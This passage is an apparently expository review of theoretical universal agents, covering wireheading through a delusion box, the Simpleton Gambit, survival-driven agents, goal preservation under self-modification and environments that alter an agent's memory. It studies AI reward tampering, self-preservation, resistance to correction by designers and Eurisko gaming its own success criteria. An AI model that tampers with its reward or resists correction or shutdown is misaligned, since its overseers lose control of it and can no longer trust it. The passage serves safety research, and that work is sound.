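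The agents are being compared on how well each sticks to its goal, but the knowledge-seeking agent's goal is of little use to anyone else. A knowledge-seeking cleaning robot would study the floor until it could predict everything about it, and might flood the room to see what happened. It would have no reason to mop up afterwards. A knowledge-seeking agent in a hospital would find a drug that kills patients as interesting as one that cures them, provided it learned as much from each. The agent has some reason not to destroy things, since it can't learn from something that no longer exists, but that reason lasts only while there is more to learn from them. The agent would also try to survive so that it could go on learning.

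The feature that protects this agent from wireheading also makes it hard to direct. Humans can set a reinforcement learner's task through its reward channel, even though the agent can corrupt that channel. The knowledge-seeker's utility depends only on its prior and its history, so its designers have nowhere to specify a task.

Orseau valued the knowledge-seeking agent partly because a reinforcement learner has to divide its time between collecting rewards and looking for better ones, whereas for a knowledge-seeker "exploration is exploitation". But in the 2013 interview he did not discuss what people would gain from such an agent. When Muehlhauser asked about routes to artificial general intelligence, Orseau called approximations of AIXI "very plausible" and reinforcement learning "very promising", and did not name the knowledge-seeker.

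Other researchers have used knowledge-seeking to make reward maximizers explore more. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore. It follows the information-seeking policy for a while whenever the expected information gain is above a threshold, and otherwise pursues reward. Under suitable discounting, BayesExp's average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks to zero. The agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) is more likely to explore the more information it expects to gain.

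Agents like these have a reward that can be faked, so the argument of Statement 1 applies to them again. It may apply more strongly than it does to AIXI, because they are less likely to stop exploring before they find the box. An agent with BayesExp's rule would have a reason to try a box whose effects it didn't know, and then, in its next reward-seeking phase, a reason to keep using it.

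## Agents whose code can be changed: the Simpleton Gambit and survival

The code of the agents described so far ran on a private tape that nothing could change, so they risked nothing by using the delusion box to change everything they saw. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) removed part of this protection. Its agent, also patterned closely on AIXI, can rewrite its own code, and the environment can read that code but not write it.

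### The Simpleton Gambit

In what Orseau and Ring call the Simpleton Gambit, an environment that reads the agent's code offers the agent a very high reward for turning itself into a simpleton, a program that always takes the same action. They used the gambit to discuss whether different agents would choose to modify themselves to their own detriment.

The environment cannot enforce the bargain in Hutter's model, where it sees only the agent's actions. It could reward the agent for repeating one action, but the agent could stop repeating it as soon as the rewards ended. An environment that reads the agent's code can withhold the reward until the agent has given up its ability to stop.

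Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step and the agent counts 100 steps. If the offer is genuine, the simpleton earns 1 per step, or 100 in total. If it is false, the simpleton's one action happens to earn 0.1 per step, or 10 in total. With credence $p$ that the offer is genuine, a reinforcement learner accepts when

$$100p + 10(1-p) > 60 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 5/9$$

The optimal version of the agent knows the true environment, so it accepts a genuine offer and refuses a false one. The learning version can misjudge the offer. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* entry, an agent that accepts by mistake gets a very low payoff because it can no longer act. Here it gets 10 instead of 60.

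The threshold of 56 percent is far above the 1.5 percent at which a similar agent would try the delusion box, because that agent could go back to work if nothing happened, while a simpleton can't. Experience also doesn't help the learner much, because a genuine offer and a false one can look the same until the agent accepts.

By its own standards, an agent that accepts a genuine offer loses nothing, since 100 is more than 60. Everitt (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, concluded that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. The reinforcement learner in the example meets both conditions and still becomes a program that can't clean a floor. The loss falls on the designers, who set up the reward to get clean floors. (Changes to the goal itself are the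 subject of the next section.)

For the other agents, the offer would have to consist of something other than reward. Their definitions indicate what it would take.

The goal-seeker would want the observations that meet its goal. In the earlier example, it needs ten steps to see three signs by walking and three steps if something else supplies them. Accepting is worth $p \cdot 2^{-3}$ and refusing is worth $2^{-10}$, so the agent accepts once $p$ exceeds 1/128. For the delusion box, 1/128 was only an upper limit on the threshold. Here it is the exact threshold, provided the simpleton never meets the goal by accident, because a simpleton can't walk past the signs after a failed attempt.

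The prediction-seeker would accept the gambit in exchange for a perfectly predictable future if it otherwise expected to keep making errors. The knowledge-seeker resists the delusion box because it already knows whatever it would put there, but it can still accept the gambit, because the environment can contain things it doesn't know. It would accept if the environment offered to read the simpleton an encyclopedia and this would rule out more programs by the step that counts than the agent could rule out by its own experiments. The optimal version of each agent accepts only genuine offers that are better than its alternatives, while the learning version has to rely on its credence in the offer.

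### Letting the environment write the code

In the delusion-box paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment write the code as well as read it. The agent's code now lies in the inner environment, along with the floor and the dirt. An oracle, which is an infinitely fast computer outside the environment, runs the code. The environment can therefore corrupt the code, but it can't slow the oracle down or switch it off. (Orseau and Ring gave up this last protection in 2012, when they let the environment do the computing too.)

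Each step now works as follows:

1. The oracle runs the current code $c_{t-1}$ on the history. The result is a compound action $\langle d_t, a^e_t, c'_t \rangle$, made up of a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and the code that the agent proposes for the next step.
2. The inner environment takes in the ordinary action and the proposed code. It returns an observation and the code $c_t$ that will actually run next.
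3. The observation passes through the box, which turns it into $o''_t$. The code does not pass through the box. The agent receives both, as $o_t = \langle o''_t, c_t \rangle$.

The agent may not end up with the code it proposes. A cleaning robot might propose an exact copy of its current code, then roll into a puddle and come out with damaged code.

An agent is "mortal" in this sense if its code can change into something that no longer pursues its utility function. In the companion paper, only the agent could cause this, by rewriting itself badly, but here the environment can too. After the agent dies, the oracle runs whatever code comes next, and observations and rewards keep arriving.

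The old decision rule assumed that the agent would make the best choice at every later step. A mortal agent can't assume this, so Ring and Orseau changed the rule:

$$v_t(h,a) = \sum_{o = \langle o'', c \rangle} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\, w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t(h', c(h')) \,\big], \qquad h' = hao$$

The new rule replaces the "max" in the old one with $c(h')$, the action that the returned code $c$ would take after the longer history $h'$. If the agent expects the environment to return a simpleton, it calculates its future value from the simpleton's actions.

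The change also matters when the code stays intact. At each step, a reinforcement learner counts $m+1$ rewards starting from that step, so this window moves forward with each step. A later choice may therefore not be the best one for the rewards counted earlier, and the new rule takes this into account.

### The survival agent

To study how mortality affects the other agents, Ring and Orseau introduce an agent whose only goal is to survive. Its utility at step $t$ is 1 if its code is still the original, $c_t = c_0$, and 0 otherwise. It has the same horizon function as the reinforcement learner, so it tries to keep its code unchanged over the next $m+1$ steps.

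The survival agent can't use the delusion box to fake success, because its utility depends on the code that will actually run, which never passes through the box. Ring and Orseau consider it "intuitively clear" that the agent avoids the box, since it values information about threats to its code and the box provides none. They allow for exceptions, such as an environment that modifies the agent unless it uses the box. (The inner environment can't read the program in the box, but it can read the code that writes the program.)

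The survival agent also benefits from exploring, as long as it can do so safely. Statement 5 is that it will nevertheless stop exploring in some environments. The argument uses an environment $q_A$ with two actions:

$$o_t = \begin{cases} \langle 0, 0 \rangle & \text{if } a^e_t = 0 \text{ and } c_{t-1} = c_0 \\ \langle 0, c_0 \rangle & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the agent takes action 1, nothing happens to it. If it takes action 0, the environment deletes its code for one step and then restores it. The lost step works as a negative reward.

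Say the agent counts 100 steps, and let $\varepsilon$ be its credence that the world is not $q_A$ and that trying action 0 once more would help. In that case, the most that trying could achieve is 100 intact steps instead of none. If the world is $q_A$, trying yields 99 intact steps and not trying yields 100. The agent is therefore certain not to try once

$$99(1-\varepsilon) + 100\varepsilon < 100(1-\varepsilon) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \varepsilon < 1/101$$

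Each deletion rules out the programs in which action 0 would have been harmless that time. Some of the remaining programs make it harmless later, but they need extra bits to specify when, so they tend to have little weight. Ring and Orseau take this technique from Orseau's 2010 result about AIXI. If the real world behaves like $q_A$ only up to the agent's last attempt and then changes, the agent will never find out, even if action 0 would by then reveal how to avoid a real danger.

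AIXI shares the weakness that Statement 5 identifies in the survival agent. But the statement shows that an environment can train an agent without a reward channel, just by threatening its code.

### When a reward maximizer becomes a survival agent

Statement 6 is that, in a special case, the optimal reinforcement learner with a delusion box is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. The special case has two conditions:

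- The agent's code can only be the original $c_0$ or a simpleton $A_0$, whose action is always $\langle 0, 0, A_0 \rangle$. The simpleton makes the box output 0, so its reward is 0.
- The part of the observation that isn't reward has room for everything the inner environment outputs. The agent can thus fake its reward and still see the true one.

The two agents have the same horizon function, so only their utility functions need to match. The reinforcement learner has utility 1 exactly when $r_t = 1$. The claim is therefore that $r_t = 1$ if and only if $c_{t-1} = c_0$, where $c_{t-1}$ is the code that chose the action at step $t$.

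If the code is intact, the reward is 1 ($c_{t-1} = c_0 \Rightarrow r_t = 1$). This direction assumes an optimal agent with a working delusion box. Such an agent can set its reward to 1, so a lower reward would mean that it was not acting optimally. The argument also assumes that faking the reward carries no risk. It would fail in an environment that read the agent's code and deleted any agent that faked its reward.

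If the reward is 1, the code is intact ($r_t = 1 \Rightarrow c_{t-1} = c_0$). This direction assumes that the code can only be $c_0$ or $A_0$. If it were $A_0$, the reward would be 0.

Neither direction uses the condition about seeing the true reward, because the optimal agent knows its environment and can predict everything the environment will output. The condition matters for the learner, which still has to watch for danger.

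The definition of the survival agent uses $c_t$, the code after the step, while the argument for Statement 6 uses $c_{t-1}$, the code before it. With a horizon of one step ($m=0$), the reinforcement learner sets its next reward to 1 and has no reason to protect its code afterwards, but the survival agent, as originally defined, still protects its code. With a horizon of 100 steps, the two agents differ only over the last step of the window. Defining survival with $c_{t-1}$ would remove this small mismatch in timing.

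The limit to two codes matters more. If a third code were possible, a simpleton that always makes the box output 1, it would earn a perfect reward with code other than $c_0$, and the second direction would fail. In a world without threats, the reinforcement learner would lose nothing by becoming this program, but the survival agent would refuse. The reinforcement learner protects its code only as long as other codes would collect less reward.

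Even so, the special case shows how mortality changes the effects of the delusion box. A robot might earn 0.6 per step for cleaning a corridor, with a 1 percent chance at each step that someone replaces its code with the simpleton. It would be safe in a locked cupboard but earn nothing. Over 100 steps in the corridor, it can expect to collect reward with its code intact on about 63.4.

| | Corridor | Cupboard |
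|---|---|---|
| Expected reward without the box | 38.0 | 0 |
| Expected reward with the box | 63.4 | 100 |

The robot accepts the danger in order to work when it has no box, but hides when it has one. Once it controls its reward, it uses its ordinary actions only to stay intact, whereas the immortal agent has no use for them.

Ring and Orseau conclude that optimal real-world reinforcement learners with access to a delusion box can behave precisely like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They also think it reasonable to assume that the learner will behave similarly and become identical in the limit. The argument for Statement 6 covers neither claim, because it concerns only two possible codes and an agent that already knows its environment.

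### The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker

These two agents have to replace their observations to use the box, which makes hiding harder because they can't see threats coming. Ring and Orseau expect the goal-seeker's behaviour to depend heavily on its goal. It might first look for a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with the environment, and then use the box for as long as it needs. Or it might pursue the goal without the box, unless doing so is dangerous, in which case it may choose the box. The agent whose goal is to see three signs needs only three safe steps, so it has little reason to look for a safe state first.

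For the prediction-seeker, Ring and Orseau use a different simpleton that makes the box pass on the real observations unchanged. If the world is highly complex, an agent that becomes this simpleton will make a long run of wrong predictions, so the optimal prediction-seeker protects its code much as the survival agent does. The learning version faces what they call a "cruel dilemma". It has to look at the world to live longer, but looking may be dangerous in itself and always risks a wrong prediction. Ring and Orseau think this agent will probably find the box quite appealing.

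### The knowledge-seeker

The knowledge-seeker also has a reason to survive, because it can't choose good experiments once its code is gone. But according to Statement 7, it can't be reduced to a survival agent. To make the argument clearer, Ring and Orseau replace the knowledge-seeker with a related surprise-seeking agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction. They assume that a modified agent receives only a predictable 0.

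If the agent is surprised, its code must be intact, because a modified agent never sees anything unexpected. But intact code doesn't guarantee a surprise. An agent can be in perfect health and correctly predict everything in front of it. Only one of the two directions holds, so surviving is necessary for this agent but not sufficient. (The paper labels the two arrows the other way round, but the reasons it gives are clear.)

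In the corridor example, a surprise-seeker that stayed in the cupboard would soon run out of surprises. If the corridor surprised it at every other step, it could expect about 32 surprises there over 100 steps, despite the danger, so it would leave the cupboard. Ring and Orseau describe the knowledge-seeking agent as "somewhat more timorous" under the threat of death, but still behaving as expected.

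The argument shows that the two agents can't be equivalent through matching utility functions, but not that they behave differently in every world. If the cupboard contained the television with its 1,000 patterns of static, the surprise-seeker would be surprised at 999 steps out of 1,000 for as long as it survived, so it would lock the door and stay inside like a survival agent. Statement 7 is therefore best supported in the deterministic worlds for which Ring and Orseau defined their agents. KL-KSA, which gives noise no value, would still leave the cupboard.

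### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe death without putting the agent's code in the environment. They say an agent dies when it receives no further observations. It then takes no further actions, because an agent is a rule for choosing actions after observations.

AIXI's prior already allows for this. Some of its programs stop, or run forever without producing their next output. The probabilities of all possible observations can therefore add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die at this step:

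$$L(ha) = 1 - \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)$$

If programs with 90 percent of the surviving weight produce an observation after action $a$ and the rest produce nothing, the estimated probability of death is 10 percent. A probability distribution with such a gap is called a semimeasure, and the missing probability, which here represents death, is called "semimeasure loss".

They prove that an agent values this kind of death exactly as it would value a permanent state with reward 0. A plan's value is the sum of its possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability. Missing futures and futures with a reward of 0 both add nothing to this sum. The agent therefore needs no explicit concept of death to take it into account.

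But 0 can be a good or a bad reward, depending on the scale. Normally, adding the same number to every reward makes no difference to the agent's choices. Here it does, because the implicit reward for death stays at 0. Take an agent that can work for 100 steps at 0.6 per step or die at once, and subtract 1 from every reward:

| | Work for 100 steps | Die at once |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards from 0 to 1 | 60 | 0 |
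| Rewards from −1 to 0 | −40 | 0 |
| Rewards from −1 to 0, with an explicit death state that shifts too | −40 | −100 |

The agent in the first row avoids death and the one in the second seeks it. Adding 1 back to every reward turns the suicidal agent into a self-preserving one. In the third row, the normal case, every outcome moves by the same amount and the agent keeps working. The size of the shift matters, because if the designers subtracted only 0.5, work would still be worth 10 and the agent would live. Martin and colleagues' theorems cover the clear-cut cases, in which an agent knows its environment and can take an action that is certain to kill it immediately.

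Statement 6 depends on the reward scale in the same way. Its simpleton makes the box output a reward of 0, which is the worst possible reward on a scale from 0 to 1. On a scale from −1 to 0 it would be the best, so the reinforcement learner would have no reason to avoid becoming the simpleton.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety measure. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. A delusion box could also defeat the measure, because an agent that can set its own reward to 0 would gain nothing by dying. The designers would have to keep the maximum reward below 0, so that even the highest faked reward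 was worse than death.

Surviving also makes a learning agent overconfident about its safety. Suppose it gives equal credence to a safe world and to a world in which every step carries a 10 percent chance of death. After it has survived 20 steps, its credence in the dangerous world has fallen to about 11 percent, even if that world is the real one. Only the agent's death could have raised this credence, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death along its actual path goes to zero, whatever the true risk is.

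This counts against Ring and Orseau's expectation that the learning reinforcement learner will end up identical to the optimal survival agent. If a simpleton permanently replaces the original code, the original code only runs on histories in which this hasn't happened, so it may become less careful than an agent that knows the danger. The survival agent in $q_A$ avoids this problem because each deletion lasts one step and stays in the history, where the restored agent can read it.

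An agent can keep believing that an action is deadly if it never takes that action and survives. In an example by Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so nothing reduces its belief that jumping would kill it. For the same reason, a robot that hides in the cupboard from the start gets no evidence that the corridor is safe.

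## Whether a rational agent would rewrite its own goals

An agent that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite the part that contains its goal. A cleaning robot could replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, and it would then score perfectly without cleaning anything. Researchers disagreed about whether an intelligent agent would do this.

### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions. An agent judges a change to its goal as it judges any other option, by how well it serves the goal it has now. A successor with a different goal would work towards something else, so the agent does better by its present goal if it keeps it. Yudkowsky made the same point with the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to die, so if he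 knows what the pill does, he refuses it.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) applies the argument to wireheading, using the example of a chess robot with a register in its memory that counts the games it has won. If the robot's utility function is the number in the register, the robot can just increase the number, but if its utility function is about winning games, changing the register achieves nothing.

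Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the time during which the stored function equals zero. The function might take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. Finally, in a case he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and reveal this desire to deter opponents. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) added two more cases, an impoverished system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products and a defeated military system that accepts new goals to avoid destruction.

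In the cases of revenge, payment and defeat, someone else treats the agent differently because of its goals. The Simpleton Gambit works the same way.

### The Gödel machine's rule

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, made goal preservation part of the design. The machine runs a program that deals with the world alongside a second program that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the utility function and whatever the designers know about the environment. The machine carries out a rewrite only after it has proved that

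$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

Both sides use the present utility function. The right-hand side includes the value of every later rewrite that the search might find, so a rewrite passes only if it is better than waiting for another one. The machine may replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. A robot that values clean floors could not prove this of a function that returns 1 for everything, unless the change led to cleaner floors.

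The drawback is that the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can't prove every true statement, and a machine with limited time will fail to prove many others.

### Yampolskiy's doubts

By 2013, most researchers who had written about the question agreed with Omohundro. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes an exception for the reinforcement learners of the time, which might hijack their reward function, but not for future systems that value states of the world. Yampolskiy disputed the consensus in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, a survey that a journal accepted in June 2013, and concluded that wireheading in capable self-improving optimizers remained an unsolved problem.

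Yampolskiy's historical evidence comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to discover new heuristics and revise its own. Lenat sometimes left it running overnight and found it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then avoided errors by doing nothing. Lenat fixed this by moving the code that judged success to where the program could not change it. Yampolskiy expects this to work for early systems but not for a superintelligent one, which could bypass the restriction or persuade someone to remove it.

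He also objected that no real agent can predict the consequences of a rewrite perfectly. Even if it judged 99 percent of its self-modifications correctly, a machine that makes trillions of decisions per second would "go astray as soon as it is turned on". If the errors are independent, the chance of getting 100 such decisions right is about 37 percent, and for 1,000 decisions it is about 1 in 23,000.

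These numbers overstate the objection, because most decisions are not about self-modification and many errors would consist of rejecting a good rewrite. The Gödel machine's errors are mostly of this second kind, which leaves its goal intact. But it could still prove that a harmful rewrite is useful if its axioms about the world were false.

Yampolskiy also worried that an agent which fully understood its own design might conclude that its real purpose was to fulfil goals in general. It could then swap a hard goal for an easy one.

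### Two models of self-modification

Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter worked out in 2016 which assumptions Omohundro's argument needs. In their models, every action has two parts. One is an ordinary action in the world, such as sweeping, and the other determines what the agent will be like at the next step.

- In the policy model, the agent chooses its next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every history.
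- In the utility model, the agent chooses its next utility function, $u_{t+1}$. Its next policy is then whichever one is best by that function.

The agent leaves itself unchanged by choosing the policy or utility function it already has. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a single policy can respond differently as the history grows.

In the policy model, a policy takes the whole history as input, including past modifications, so there are always more possible policies than the agent could have as options. The agent therefore chooses from a list of policy names, such as computer programs, and some policies have no name. Everitt and colleagues prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy.

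Both models exaggerate the agent's power, since it can make any available modification at any step. They also assume that neither the utility function nor the environment responds to the modification itself. For example, the environment responds to what the robot does to the floor, but not to changes in the robot's code. This assumption excludes the Simpleton Gambit, Shulman's deterrent and the marketer's offer, where an agent may deliberately become something that will later act badly by its original standards.

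### Three ways to value the future

Let $h'$ be the history after the agent takes action $a$ at step $t$ and receives an observation. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of utility at each later step. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to calculate the value $Q$ of an action:

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,\big]$$

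$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_t(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_t(h') + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\,\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the observations that might follow. $V^{\pi}$ is the value of the rest of the future if policy $\pi$ picks the next action, calculated by the rule given in the line where it appears.

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent scores the whole future with its present function but assumes its present policy will keep choosing the actions, even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent also scores the future with its present function, but it works out what its modified successor would do. Ring and Orseau's rule for mortal agents has the same form as the realistic agent's, since it uses the action that the returned code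 would take.

### A robot that can make everything worth 1

Suppose a robot can *sweep*, which is worth 0.6 per step by its original utility function, or *idle*, which is worth 0. It can also *keep* that function or *install* one that returns 1 for everything. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a constant utility of $x$ per step adds up to $10x$, so sweeping forever is worth 6.

After installation, sweeping and idling are equally good by the new function. The robot breaks ties alphabetically, as before, so it idles.

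| Agent | Value of keeping | Value of installing | What it does | Result by the original function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Installs and idles from the start | 0 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Sweeps once, installs, then idles | 0.6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps its function and sweeps | 6 |

The hedonistic robot counts 1 at every step once it installs the new function. If it kept the old one for one step first, its total would be at most 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6.

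The ignorant robot expects to go on sweeping either way, so it rates both options equally and installs the new function only because *install* comes before *keep* alphabetically. The realistic robot foresees that it will sweep for one step and then idle, which is worth 0.6 by its present function.

### The theorems

Theorem 14 extends the hedonistic robot's choice to every environment. A policy that always installs the constant function is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever else it does in the world. The constant function gives every future step a utility of 1, so the discounted total is $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and no policy can do better because utility never exceeds 1.

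Everitt and colleagues note that the result also holds if this agent correctly predicts its successor's actions, because it will score those actions with the new function too. They leave open whether the agent, once it has changed its goal, will care only about surviving to keep its perfect score or will not care whether anyone switches it off.

By Theorem 15, two policies that differ only in one modification have the same value for an ignorant agent. Both take the same ordinary action, and neither the environment nor the utility function depends on the modification. The agent also assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions, so it expects the same observations and utility from both. Such an agent might install the constant function or damage its own circuitry, depending on how it breaks ties.

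Theorem 16 concerns a realistic agent whose first policy, $\pi_1$, is optimal by its first utility function. Every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions by that function:

$$Q_1^{\text{realistic}}(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\text{realistic}}(h\,\pi_1(h))$$

The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the policy at step $t$ is optimal and can choose between two successors, $\pi_1$ and one that would act worse than $\pi_1$ after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so the worse successor has a strictly lower expected value and the policy at step $t$ rejects it. The policy at step $t+1$ is therefore also optimal. Since the first policy is optimal, all the later ones are too.

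This covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later policy might act badly in situations it will never bring about.

The theorem also protects the agent's behaviour, not the text of its utility function. A realistic robot that broke ties in favour of sweeping would lose nothing by installing the constant function, because it would go on sweeping. The agent may also accept useful changes, such as faster code that makes the same choices. A utility function that penalized every self-modification would block these changes.

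Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. This guarantee is weak because it also holds for the ignorant agent, which can still ruin itself. Theorem 16, by contrast, covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because a realistic agent's value function is the expected utility, by its original utility function, of what its modified self will do. For agents that use this value function, the theorems support Omohundro's argument. They don't show that an agent will come to use it as it grows more intelligent. Yampolskiy feared an agent whose real purpose is to fulfil whatever goals it has. Such an agent is hedonistic, and his worry about it is correct.

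### Agents that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if each choice may fall short of the best one by a small amount $\varepsilon$. After $t$ steps of possible self-modification, the agent may lose as much as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

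The loss can grow exponentially because the agent discounts the future. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a loss of 0.1 that begins 22 steps from now counts as only about 0.01 today. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may therefore accept a successor that will lose ten times that much after those 22 steps. From step 67, the possible loss reaches 10, the total value available.

Other kinds of error don't grow this way. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by 0.01, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10, however long it runs. If its beliefs about the environment are off by 0.01 instead, it loses at most about 1.65. In both cases, the ability to self-modify doesn't increase the worst-case loss.

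This makes Yampolskiy's objection more precise. A wrong belief about the floor is relatively harmless, but a mistake in working out which rewrite is best can produce a successor that makes worse mistakes. Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would deteriorate as badly as in these worst cases. Their model also gives human operators no way to correct the agent.

### What a stable goal leaves open

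A realistic agent protects its original utility function even if the designers got it wrong. Omohundro's chess robot would resist attempts to make it play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. If the cleaning robot's designers had forgotten to give any value to the furniture, the robot would have a reason to stop them from adding it later. Goal preservation is therefore a defect if the designers want the agent to be *corrigible*, meaning that it lets them correct it.

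The agent may also remove features that its designers added. To make it explore, they might program it to take a random action on 1 percent of steps. Those actions usually lower its expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop taking them. If its utility function is designed to change as it learns what people want, it also has a reason to prevent that change. Everitt and colleagues list both problems as open.

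Their theorems also assume that the agent knows which of its actions modify it and how. A robot that has to learn this from experience might have to run a command to discover that it changes the robot's utility function, and the robot would then judge the result by the new function.

The theorems do not address tampering with inputs, for which Everitt and colleagues reserve the word "wireheading" and which they treat separately from changes to the utility function. A realistic robot whose utility function is its latest reward still has reason to use the delusion box. It also protects its utility function, because a successor with a different goal might stop sending the box the program that fakes the reward.

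Schmidhuber describes a similar outcome for the Gödel machine in environments where it gets the most reward by repeating one action that activates its "pleasure center". The machine may then delete most of its software, including its proof search, after proving that this is an improvement under its present utility function.

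## Agents stored in and computed by their environment

Unlike any real robot, the mortal agents of 2011 still had a perfect record of their own history and an infinitely fast computer outside the world to run their code. In 2012, Orseau and Ring removed both. They first let the environment alter the agent's memory, then its memory and code together, and finally had the environment do the agent's computing as well.

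### Memory that the environment can alter

In Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, the agent's code is safe but its memory $m_t$ is not. At each step, the environment outputs the whole of the agent's next memory:

$$m_{t+1} = o_t, \qquad a_t = \arg\max_{a} V(m_t, a)$$

$V$ is the usual value function, but the agent applies it to the contents of its memory instead of the true history. For example, a cleaning robot might falsely remember mopping the kitchen and plan the rest of its day accordingly.

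The agent can detect some forgeries. It knows its own code, so it can work out what it would have done at every point in the record. If the record shows a left turn where its code would have turned right, the record is false.

But an environment can keep tampering with the record and pass this check forever. Suppose it leaves the record intact for ten steps, deletes the last five, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats. After 1,000 steps, it has tampered 100 times and the record holds only 500 steps. Every action in the record is still the one the agent would have chosen, because the environment deleted the actions that followed the observation it changed.

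An agent with a reliable clock would notice the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that some environments can still fool a reinforcement learner or a prediction-seeker any number of times, because these agents can settle into predictable behaviour. The environment can then calculate two complete false pasts, each with the right length and the right actions. It swaps them at every step, so that the agent remembers having only ever seen 0, then having only ever seen 1.

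The knowledge-seeking agent is harder to fool. If an environment could predict all its actions, there could be two worlds that differ only in how they respond to an action the agent never takes. The agent would never find out which world it was in, which contradicts Orseau's proof that it learns its environment. An environment can therefore alter the agent's memory undetected only a finite number of times. Orseau and Ring admit a gap in this argument, because an environment might be able to forge a past by some simple transformation of the true one, without predicting anything.

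### Why some environments call for random behaviour

A theorem in the memory paper describes an environment in which every deterministic agent fails. The environment resets the agent's memory to the same state after each of the first two steps and records the second action. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 for any action except that one. If the agent repeats the recorded action, the environment gives a reward of 0 and resets the memory again.

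A deterministic agent always does the same thing when it has the same memory, so it repeats its second action forever and earns nothing. An agent that chooses at random among $n$ actions earns $1 - 1/n$ per step on average, or 0.75 with four actions. (The paper gives the average as $1/n$, which agrees with its own construction only for $n=2$.)

The same thing could happen to a robot stuck behind a chair if something wiped its memory after every failed attempt to get out. It would try the same turn each time. A pseudorandom number generator wouldn't help, because it keeps its state in the memory that the environment resets. In Hutter's model, AIXI never needs randomness because its history grows at every step, so it is never in the same state twice.

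An agent that knows its memory may be false has to ask which environments would have produced that memory. It doesn't know what it did in the past, or even how many steps have gone by. Orseau and Ring suggest the following probability for a memory $m$:

$$\overset{*}{\rho}(m) = \sum_{q}\ \sum_{t}\ \sum_{a_{1:t}\,:\;q(a_{1:t})_t = m} w_q\,\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma\,|A|^t}$$

Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of these step weights. The formula uses the fraction of the $|A|^t$ possible sequences of $t$ actions that would lead $q$ to write $m$ at step $t$.

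Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its memory consists of 20 ones. A "copycat" environment, which writes the agent's actions into its memory, produces this memory for only one of the $2^{20}$ possible action sequences. An environment that adds a one at every step produces it whatever the agent does. If the two environments have equal priors, the second is therefore about a million times as probable given this memory.

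This would be a bad inference for an agent whose code always chooses 1. Orseau and Ring count all action sequences equally to avoid a regress. The agent would otherwise have to work out what it did earlier by simulating its earlier self, which also had an unreliable memory and faced the same problem. They suspect there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

The agent can also wirehead in a new way, through its memory. In this model, utility depends on the memory the environment writes, so an agent that values remembering a clean floor gains as much from a false memory of one as from a clean floor. It can wirehead without a delusion box if it can get the environment to write that false memory.

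### Code and memory in the environment

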